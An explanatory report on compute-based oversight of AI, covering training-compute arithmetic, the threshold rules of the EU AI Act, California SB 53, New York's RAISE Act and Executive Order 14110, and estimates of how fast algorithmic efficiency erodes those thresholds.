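# Compute-based oversight of AI under algorithmic efficiency, inference scaling and decentralized training

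## What does counting training compute let a government see?

Compute-based oversight of AI means finding potentially dangerous AI development through the computing it uses. Governments impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing to train, and they track where large numbers of AI chips are located. The first such rule was US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The European Union, California and New York have since put similar thresholds into law. All of these rules depend on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is fairly easy to calculate.

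### Training and its arithmetic

An AI model at issue here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. During pre-training, the model processes a huge amount of text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It predicts the next token, and a program measures the error and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. Post-training follows, and can include fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Inference compute is the computing used to produce answers once the finished model is in use.

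Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers. One such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of them. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from a law and technology journal, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the speedometer reading. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that an Nvidia A100 chip, with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

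For a standard language model there is a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the work that each parameter causes for each token: one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and about twice as much again when the program traces the error back through the parameters. (Some models use only part of their parameters on any one token, and for these N counts only the active part.)

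Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was pre-trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A single A100 running at top speed would need about 200,000 weeks to do that, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

A developer chooses both N and D, so it knows the total compute, at least roughly, before the run starts. Someone who hasn't seen the design can reach a similar figure from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the duration of the run and the share of top speed that the chips achieved. There is no standard way to measure training compute. Heim and Koessler think the details hardly matter while the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems right for telling one generation of models from the next, but the details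 could matter to a developer whose run falls close to a legal threshold.

### Declarations, clusters and buildings

Under a compute threshold for models, a developer tells the government or the public that it has a model above the line. The wording of the rule determines how early this happens. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report ongoing and even planned training. New York's RAISE Act covers anyone who has begun to train a model and intends to pass the line, but the main public document, a transparency report, comes later and is due by the time the model is deployed, according to the amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026). That report must give such things as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and file a separate statement with a state office, naming the developer's owners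 and contact persons. Neither list of required items includes the compute total, though the office may ask for more information. New York therefore learns mostly who builds frontier models and how those developers handle risk, and little about how much compute any particular training run used.

The state gets some information about unreleased models. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state, large developers must send it a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

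Such declarations depend largely on the developer's honesty. The New York State Senate bill sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a large developer fails to correct false information in its disclosure statement, but it provides no technical way to check how much compute a training run used.

Cluster reporting covers hardware, regardless of which model runs on it. Executive Order 14110 had a separate test for clusters. As Harned describes it in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the test covered a single data center with networking of 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations, a figure the order states per second. That capacity is equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At its theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days; at 40 percent of that speed, it would take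 about a month. A government that knows of the cluster therefore knows, before any training begins, that its owner could produce a very large model within weeks. It does not know whether the owner will, because the same chips can also serve a finished model to customers.

Some proposed international treaties combine both kinds of limit and set the cluster limit far lower. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Three of those four would license or monitor clusters, one starting at 10^18 FLOP/s and another at just 16 H100s. The strictest of them also bans training above 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s at top speed would need about two years to perform that much computation, so a cluster limit of this kind determines how long a run on unmonitored chips would have to last to reach the training limit.

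A government can observe sites and chip purchases without the developer's cooperation. This can also give it the earliest view, since a company has to order chips and put up a building before it trains anything. Such observation is practical because the industry is concentrated. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, and that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end ones. Few companies supply the memory and the lithography machines. A government can in principle follow chips from the factory to the data center. Smuggled chips leave no record of that path, though, and states may refuse to open military data centers to anyone.

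Governments could also get information from cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Executive Order 14110 called for American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report on them. A proposed rule would have limited the reports to customers training large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

Information about sites and purchases reveals capacity, so, like cluster reports, it cannot by itself identify a model. It is useful partly as a check on what developers declare. If a developer declares 10^25 FLOP of training compute but its chips could have performed fifty times as much in the same months, an official has a reason to ask how the rest of the capacity was used, though the answer may well be inference.

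### The rules as they stand

| Rule | Compute test | Status | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a transparency report; with yearly revenue above $500 million, also a safety framework |
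| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a transparency report and report safety incidents within 72 hours; with yearly revenue above $500 million, also a safety framework and a disclosure statement |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data; separately, clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Historical: President Trump revoked it on taking office in 2025 | Report training plans, security measures and test results; report large clusters |

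California defines a frontier model by its broad training data and general usefulness as well as its training compute, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's definition is almost the same, and both states count the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York lawmakers first defined a "large" developer by compute, then adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Governor Hochul signed that amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

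California and New York make a compute threshold part of the definition of a covered model, so a general model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside their laws. Under the EU's *Article 51*, by contrast, training with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can amend the threshold.

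The protein model ESM3 shows how this flexibility could be used. Its training took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, but *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it. ESM3 would have exceeded the American order's separate threshold for biological data, 10^23 FLOP, by a factor of ten. The definitions that California and New York use include neither a way to designate models below the threshold nor a lower threshold for biological data.

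The Commission considers several criteria for designation, including the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the training compute. The annex listing these criteria, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the Commission to infer the compute from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training, which an outsider has some chance of estimating.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

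Training compute lets a government see how large a training run will be while the developer is still planning it. A regulator would rather know what the model can do, how many people use it and what harm it could cause, but most of these facts become available only after training, and some only after release. Developers have strong reasons to estimate compute carefully, since a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. With an early estimate, a government can require, for example, good protection against theft while the run is still under way.

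A count of training compute is useful only because it is related to what a model can do. Researchers have found across many training runs that a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with lower error also tend to be better at practical tasks, though that relationship is much less smooth.

A developer also can't easily reduce a model's training compute without making the model less capable. Heim and Koessler contrast this with scores on a particular test, which a developer might be able to lower without weakening the model much. Their claim holds for a given architecture and training method, but as methods improve, the same result takes less compute.

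Few university groups or young companies can afford a training run of 10^25 operations or more, and those that can are probably able to afford the paperwork too. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. They assume that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. Harned cites estimates of $7–10 million and $70–100 million from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The EU also meant its threshold to capture only the most advanced models, which just "a handful of companies" were then developing, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

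Finally, outsiders can check the compute figure afterwards. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. This is currently the weakest argument for counting compute, because the check may not happen unless a law requires it, and New York's bill does not. A developer that owns its data centers also has no cloud company to confirm its figure.

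### A first filter, and Hooker's objection

Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". In their account, compute correlates with prediction error, error with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Because compute is an inexpensive but crude measure, they argue that it should trigger duties that are light and easy to reverse, such as notifying the government or testing the model. Burdensome or final decisions should wait for better evidence, above all the results of those tests. On this view, the threshold separates a small group of models that deserve a closer look from the great majority that almost certainly do not.

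Other fields of regulation use similar filters. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform harmful.

Two other papers support the same division of labor. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) holds that a compute figure should never decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that registering a model costs little and that the government learns a good deal from it. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until agencies can evaluate models well themselves.

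Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, still thinks the measure is too poor. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) writes that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Better data, better training methods and extra computing at the time of use all raise a model's ability without a matching rise in training compute. She also points out that none of the policies explains why its threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The treaty proposals support her point, since the four that ban training above a certain amount set limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range.

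Hooker's most striking evidence is a series of small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B does the same to BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But these comparisons are of size, and the laws are based on compute. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. The 6 × N × D estimate gives roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute despite being more than twenty times as large. The example still supports Hooker, because the model trained with less compute won, but it does so much less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

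She also argues that researchers are bad at foreseeing which abilities will appear at which scale, so a legislator cannot know where to put the line. A well-known example is arithmetic in the development of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. Early versions scored close to zero, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* uses this case to argue instead that a government has good reason to examine the largest models closely, since new abilities can appear without warning as models grow. Both readings seem fair, because surprises at the largest scales justify examining those models but don't help a legislator choose the threshold.

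Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), written for policymakers by a developer with an interest in the matter, argues that more compute does not always mean more ability. It adds that more ability does not always mean more risk, because risk also depends on the training data, the safeguards and the setting in which people use the model. The paper contrasts compute thresholds with those doctors use for low birth weight, where the link between the measure and the harm is clear and well documented, which it is not for compute.

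Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker gives too little attention to what the thresholds are for. That answers a good part of her case. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to write some reports and run some tests, and the tests will show that the model is harmless. But a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the tests, so improving the later stages of the process cannot make up for the miss. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts to each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. Whether that is necessary depends on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold, which neither side could settle in 2024.

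### Two conditions

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early and broadly favorable study, concedes that compute-based oversight is promising largely because of empirical circumstances that could change. In August 2026, Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reduced these circumstances to two conditions. Training thresholds work only if advanced models have to be trained on large, monitored clusters, and only if the models that developers can train below the threshold are not dangerous.

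He was writing about a much stricter regime than any in the table, in which governments ban training above a certain amount of compute and gather all sizeable clusters into monitored data centers. If either condition failed there, somebody could build a catastrophically dangerous model despite the ban. Today's reporting laws aim lower, and if either condition fails under them, the government does not find out about a model. The same reasoning applies, except that these laws do not themselves monitor clusters. California, New York and the EU rely on developers to come forward, and the need for large clusters helps them because it makes developers who do not report easier to notice.

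Cluster reports, site observation and chip records are useful because training is concentrated in large clusters. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may currently take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards, so a government has the most to observe during training. If developers could spread the same training over many small sites, the total compute would still exceed the legal threshold, but there might be no large site to find.

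A legal compute threshold is useful only if models trained below it lack dangerous abilities, and lawmakers have not taken this for granted. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation. As Barnett notes, improving methods bring dangerous abilities within reach of training runs below the threshold, and eventually of clusters too small for anyone to be watching.

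## How fast is the compute needed for a given ability falling?

The faster the training compute needed for a given ability falls, the sooner dangerous models become possible below a legal threshold. Researchers have found this rate hard to estimate precisely. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. A tenfold fall would take about two years at the lowest estimate and less than seven months at the highest.

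### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure an improvement in training by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute an old method needs to reach some level of performance divided by the compute a new method needs to reach the same level. If the old method needs 10^24 FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^23, the gain is 4. "Method" can cover everything except the amount of compute, including the architecture, the training procedure and the data.

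A developer can also use the gain to train a more capable model with the same amount of compute. With a gain of 4, it gets the model that the old method would have produced with four times the compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, explains in a 2026 essay that researchers often multiply the actual compute by the gain and call the result "effective compute".

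Some papers give a yearly rate and others a halving time, the time it takes for the required compute to fall by half. If the required compute falls by a factor of 3 each year, it halves about every seven and a half months, and if it falls by a factor of 10, it halves about every three and a half months.

The definition allows f to vary with scale. A new method might cut the compute needed by a factor of 2 in a small training run and by a factor of 20 in a very large one. Most studies assume f is the same at every scale, mainly because they have too little data to check.

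### Fitting lines and fitting equations

The more direct way to estimate the yearly rate is to fix a level of ability and track how much compute it takes to reach it. A researcher chooses a score on a benchmark (a standard test for models), finds the first model to reach it, then looks for later models that did so with less compute than any before them. On a chart of the logarithm of compute against release date, these models should form a falling line, and its slope gives the yearly rate.

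In practice, the trend lines rest on very few points. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a line wherever at least three models in a band of ability had each set a new low for compute. Across ten overlapping bands, they estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. Models released close together can produce absurd rates. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute, which extrapolates to a 240-million-fold improvement a year.

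The alternative is to write down an equation that links compute, ability and time, and fit it to all the models at once. This needs a single scale of ability, which individual benchmarks can't provide, because models go from failing them to nearly perfect scores within a year or two. Ho and colleagues built such a scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability overtakes the difficulty. They then assumed that

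A = k × ln C + b

A is a model's ability and C is its training compute. The slope k measures how much ability increases with compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe, so that differences in ability should come from compute alone. Only three such families had enough data, all from Meta with four models each, and their average slope was 0.168. With that slope, b can be calculated for every other model. Among models at the frontier of ability, b rose by 0.297 a year.

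If b rises by 0.297 and A stays the same, ln C has to fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or roughly 6, each year.

Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, modest errors in it have large effects on the estimated rate. The Llama 2 family has a slope of 0.20, which implies a rate of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 has a slope of 0.12, which implies 20 times. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different. Their central estimate is 6 times a year, with a range of 1 to 50. When they followed the models with the highest b instead of the most able models, the central estimate rose to 9.

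### What the estimates say

The most familiar figure comes from an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted an equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports. That is a rate of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the paper's total as about 22,000 times over the whole period. (An even spread over eleven years would give 2.5 times a year, so the two figures don't quite match, but both are well inside the interval.)

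Image recognition had shown similar progress. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model of 2012, fell 44-fold.

Policy writing still uses the 2024 estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a rate of 2 to 6 times a year, almost exactly the range that the interval above implies. It estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 5 times a year. Ho and colleagues likewise find that about half of the yearly rise in frontier ability would remain if training compute stopped growing.

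More recent data suggest faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Barnett's colleague Scher, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with ability scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and fitted a line to the decline in compute needed at each of several ability levels. At the median slope, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted mean gives a factor of 60, but Scher chose the weights subjectively. He expects a factor of about 20 for the following year.

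*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to support the older figure of a factor of 3 a year. It uses the prices companies charged for models between April 2024 and October 2025 to calculate the cost of running each model through a benchmark. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To separate technical progress from price competition, the study looks at open-weight models, which should sell close to cost because any company can offer them. After the fall in hardware prices is divided out, a factor of about 3 a year remains.

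But this measures how cheaply people can use finished models, and is weak evidence about training. A developer can cut running costs by training a smaller model for longer, which may not save any training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post by a self-described non-expert, attributes most of the fall to small models trained on the outputs of ever better large ones.

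Ho's essay gives his personal best guess, based on the published estimates and their faults. He guesses that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, counting all training compute. He adds that he might give a different number on another day.

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training compute, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 (95% interval) |
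| Ho and colleagues, fitted equation | Training compute, models from 2023 on | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, fitted lines | The same | 10 times (median) | 2–400 across ability bands |
| MIRI, fitted lines | Training compute with post-training, 2023–2025 | 16 times (median), 60 (weighted mean) | |
| MIRI, Scher's expectation | The next year | 20 times | 2–200 (80% interval) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's judgement | All training compute | 10 times | 2–50 (80% interval) |
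| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open-weight models, science questions | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 (90% interval) |

Tadepalli needed a single number for an economic model of AI research, so he pooled four estimates and got about 2.5 times a year. He gave half the weight to the price study because the model concerns the cost of running AI systems. The judgements of Ho and Scher fit a threshold on training compute better, because both include post-training, which California and New York also count. Their intervals are very wide, though. A regulator who accepted Ho's would have to plan for the compute needed to halve in anywhere from two months to a year.

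### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things over different years. The largest gap in the data concerns post-training. Developers publish little about how much compute they spend on it, and Ho thinks that none of the estimates he collected properly captures its progress. Post-training matters most for reasoning models, where it teaches the model to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the step from ordinary to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although the new models cost more to run. A data set that ends in 2023 misses this step. In one that covers only 2023 to 2025, the step greatly raises the yearly rate, even though a jump of that size may not happen again.

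Few developers now disclose even their pre-training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Many models are left out of the analysis because nobody can estimate theirs. Ho found fitted lines in the literature which implied that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of as much as 30,000 a year. Such implausible results lower confidence in the more plausible numbers that come from the same method.

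Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make scores rise faster than real ability. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which large developers had published scores with benchmarks on which they hadn't. Models did slightly better on the first group, by about two months' worth of progress, a difference that could be due to chance. The check can't detect tuning that raises scores on both groups. Ho guesses that tuning should make people slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates.

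Parker Whitfill's *Note on selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* (2025) makes a more serious criticism. The 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time, which is obviously false. If laboratories with better methods also tend to use more compute, or less, an equation that ignores the difference in methods will overestimate or underestimate the effect of compute, and the yearly rate of progress will be wrong. Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and says that the error could run in either direction, and that true progress could be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated.

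*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of the problem by estimating k within families of models that share a recipe, but it still estimates the yearly rise in b by comparing models from different companies. When k is estimated from all models pooled, the estimated rate at the frontier of ability drops from 6 to 2.7 times a year, though the authors expect pooling to lower the estimate because compute and methods improved over the same years.

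AI companies know their own compute, but their figures are hard to interpret. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was running at a factor of about 4 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises the possibility of double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its training runs then achieve 40 percent of the chips' top speed instead of 60 because the chips wait for each other. If its engineers get the figure back to 60 percent, they might record a 1.5-fold gain, even though the number of operations needed to train the model hasn't changed.

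Ho still thinks that a several-fold fall each year is well supported, because different approaches all suggest it. This argument is reasonable, but the approaches are less independent than they look. His institute supplied the compute figures for MIRI's analysis and benchmark data for the price study, and its researchers wrote most of the other papers.

### An experiment on where the gains came from

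All the estimates in the table are observational, because they compare models that companies happened to release. Gundlach and colleagues instead trained small models to find out which improvements had produced the 22,000-fold gain.

They began with ablations, in which a researcher swaps one modern component for an older one and measures how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same prediction error. The test model was a small Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters. No single component made a large difference:

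- Moving the step that rescales the numbers inside each layer, so that it comes before the layer's main calculation, gave a gain of 1.87.
- A newer rule for adjusting the parameters gave 1.67.
- A newer way of encoding the order of words gave 1.44.
- A newer activation function, the simple formula that a network applies to its intermediate results, gave 1.17.
- Different schedules for the size of the adjustments made less than 5 percent difference.

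The gains also overlapped. Four changes made to the Transformer since 2017 would have produced a 3.55-fold gain if their separate effects had multiplied, but together they produced a 1.33-fold gain. Replacing an LSTM, a type of network common in language research before the Transformer, with the full modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain. The team didn't test better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the model on each token. Including published estimates for these three would raise the 7.9-fold gain to about 76-fold, which still left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

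To see how model size matters, the team then trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, and fitted a curve to each group. For both, the part of the prediction error that training can remove falls as a power of compute. The exponent is 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so increasing compute helps Transformers more.

These exponents imply that the compute an LSTM needs to reach a given error, divided by the compute a Transformer needs, rises roughly as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute and 0.28 is 1 − 0.067/0.093. Every tenfold increase in C therefore nearly doubles the gain from switching to a Transformer. The team measured a gain of 7.9 at a high level of error and 29 at a lower one. A Transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, which suggests that the later components save about the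 same fraction of compute at any size.

The team identified one other change whose value grows with scale, a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and training tokens, the N and D in C ≈ 6 × N × D. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into parameters. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow in equal proportion. The 2020 advice wasted little compute in small runs and much more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from correcting it using published formulas rather than by experiment. They also had to assume that developers had followed the 2020 advice, and for many models nobody knows whether they did.

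Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute assumed for a typical notable model of 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from the Transformer, a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla correction and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else, or about 3,360-fold in total. Because gains multiply, their shares are best compared using logarithms. By that measure, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two scale-dependent changes, account for 88 percent of the total. Better data, untested improvements or errors in the extrapolation might explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000.

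This is a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer was trained on 40 tokens for each of its 29 million parameters, which took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. The 2023 level is about 65,000 times higher, and the legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 are far above that. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the extrapolation matters by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction. They kept performance at 10^16 FLOP fixed at its measured value, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Tadepalli quotes a total of 6,930 from an earlier version of the paper, about twice the current total.

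The conclusion that two changes account for most of the gain is more reliable because it held up under these checks. It could still be wrong if the LSTMs performed badly for lack of tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Ho adds that the gain might grow with compute at one scale but stop growing at another, which only larger experiments could settle.

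### Who benefits from scale-dependent gains?

If these results hold, a yearly rate of progress partly reflects growth in training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater at 2025's scale than at 2018's, the usual method would show a tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, even though no algorithm had improved since the switch.

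The choice of comparison therefore matters a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, the gain over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, while the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2. Tadepalli spreads the part of the historical gain that doesn't depend on scale over 2012 to 2023 and gets an improvement of only about 9 percent a year.

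Small developers have therefore benefited less than the headline rates suggest. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years. Developers at the frontier gained a factor of thousands or tens of thousands. So the spread of better algorithms alone may not bring frontier abilities within reach of someone with a few chips as quickly as a rate of 10 times a year implies.

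The contrast is less dramatic among the developers that thresholds target. An A100 chip at top speed performs 10^16 FLOP in about half a minute, and no serious developer works at that scale. If a future method had the same scale dependence as the switch to Transformers, its gain at 10^24 FLOP would be a little over a quarter of its gain at 10^26. That is a real disadvantage for the smaller developer, but it amounts to roughly one year's progress if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 or 4 each year.

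Scale may also affect who discovers improvements. A method that helps only in very large runs can look useless in a small one, and then only a developer with a large budget will notice its value. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could therefore slow algorithmic progress. That would help a government trying to restrain the most capable models, but it wouldn't stop small developers from adopting published methods.

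### The case for better data

Scale dependence does not explain some recent progress. Ho points out that models became more capable in the year before his essay although training compute hadn't grown much. He also compares GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the gain between them would be about a millionfold, and it is hard to see how DeepSeek-V3's more refined design alone could account for that.

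Better data might explain why the compute needed for a given ability is falling. Ho credits the best version of this argument to the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train models on web text with little filtering. They now remove poor material, adjust the mix of subjects, and add text that experts or other models have written to teach the skills they want. When the examples are more useful, a model needs fewer of them, and so less compute. Spending on data suggests that developers believe this. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs.

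Direct measurements are scarcer and suggest smaller effects. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of training data sets by Li and colleagues (2024), who claim a tenfold gain for their own set. Most of the older web data sets they compared were within a factor of 3 of one another. It would take several gains of these sizes to reach a factor of a thousand.

A rough check comes from nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a collection of reasoning and knowledge tests. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy puts its training cost at $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests one way to break down this fall: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8 from data. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit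 users had linked to, and nanochat on a carefully selected set of educational texts.

The post presents this split as a guess. If it is right, removing the savings from hardware and engineering, which don't reduce the number of operations, leaves a factor of 40, or about 1.7 times a year. That is well below the recent headline rates, as one would expect for a small model if the largest gains come only at scale.

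Training data may also help explain why recent estimates are higher than the one from 2024. Gundlach and colleagues measured prediction error on a fixed body of text, and the 2024 paper also relied on language-modelling performance. MIRI and the Rosetta Stone paper used benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. Developers choose data to improve those skills, so benchmark scores can rise without a similar fall in prediction error.

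Some studies found fast progress even after trying to exclude models that had learned from the outputs of stronger ones, which is evidence against data being the whole explanation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the central estimate was that the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 6 a year without such models and 5 with them. The authors can't always tell which models to exclude, because companies often don't disclose this, and many recent models probably had at least some synthetic data in training.

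How much small developers gain from better data depends on who holds it. Companies keep the material they pay experts to write, so competitors can't copy it as they could a published algorithm. But anyone can download nanochat's educational texts for free, and developers don't need a frontier budget to benefit from them.

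## How soon does a fixed threshold stop marking the dangerous models?

Any yearly rate of progress implies a date by which a given ability will slip under a given threshold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that first took C FLOP takes C / g^t FLOP after t years. It drops below a threshold T after

t = ln(C / T) / ln g

years. Suppose a developer first reaches a dangerous ability with 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is the EU's 10^25, so that C / T is 10. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, as in the most familiar estimate, somebody could reach the same ability below the threshold after ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1 years. At a tenfold fall, which is Ho's best guess, it takes one year.

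Some training runs are larger than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5 × 10^26, though it labels the estimate speculative. When an ability first appears in a run of that size, the compute needed to reproduce it takes longer to fall below the European threshold, and it also has to fall below the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 5 × 10^26 to 10^26 | From 5 × 10^26 to 10^25 |
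|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 2.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 0.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 50 times | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 1.0 year |

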